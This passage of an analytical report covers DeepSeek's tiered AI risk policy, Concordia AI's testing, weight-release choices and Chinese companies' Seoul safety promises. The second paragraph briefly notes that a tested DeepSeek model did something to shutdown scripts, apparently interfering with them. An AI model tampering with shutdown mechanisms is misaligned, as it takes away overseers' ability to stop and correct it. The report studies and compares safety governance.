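| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the leading proprietary ones | Red-line analysis, mitigations, tests without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee |
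| L3 | At or above the level of the leading proprietary models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

The tiers depend on what other companies have released, so an unchanged DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 because a rival publishes a stronger one. The model that Concordia AI tested in November was weaker than the best open-weight model in every area, so it would apparently be L1 in all of them, despite what it did to the shutdown scripts. Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing a model with what is already available, but they warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. DeepSeek's red lines offer some protection against that, but only for models in L2 and L3.

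ChinaTechNews reports that under the policy, DeepSeek will test every model without guardrails before publishing its weights, and that permission to offer a model online doesn't include permission to publish the weights. The teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that release them. However, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models.

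Concordia AI probably had some influence on the policy. DeepSeek had hired Concordia AI to test a model shortly before, and both the policy and the companion treat the choice of release channel as the central question. This evidence is circumstantial, and DeepSeek could have reached the same position on its own.

No release is known to have changed under the policy, which was only two days old on 5 December. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the tiers as applying to models that DeepSeek hasn't yet released. Future model cards must state the risks that DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing, so outsiders should soon be able to check those statements.

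Publishing any policy was a large change for DeepSeek, which had not disclosed its earlier risk tests. Experts cited by DIGITIMES in September 2025 thought Chinese companies kept such results private to avoid damaging confidence in the market.

### The other companies and the Seoul promises

Surveys by METR and the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 listed no Chinese safety framework, but DeepSeek has since published a policy. The surveys are also too early to show whether Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI, MiniMax or ByteDance published one during 2026.

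Two of them show signs of activity. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance and limits to cyber offence in Kimi, Moonshot AI's model. Neither amounts to a frontier safety framework, though a safety department might write one, and such a framework could require safeguards like the limits on Kimi.

If more Chinese companies start holding back weights, it may be hard to tell why. Graylin and colleagues found that in July 2026 laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. By late October, Concordia AI was writing about new Chinese export controls on AI, but it didn't expect them to end open-weight releases. A company could now delay a model for safety, to comply with export rules, or to sell more subscriptions first, and outsiders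 would have to rely on the company's own explanation to know which.

Z.AI has done the most of the three Chinese companies that promised a safety framework in Seoul, having used a staged release and helped write the companion. But the companion doesn't commit Z.AI to any threshold for its own models, so it doesn't fulfil the promise.

The other two, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published no framework by the time of METR's list. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but its policy is closer than the companion to what the signatories promised. It may still fall short, because the commitments require a company to stop developing a model if no safeguard can make the risk tolerable, and the conditions that ChinaTechNews describes apply only to release.
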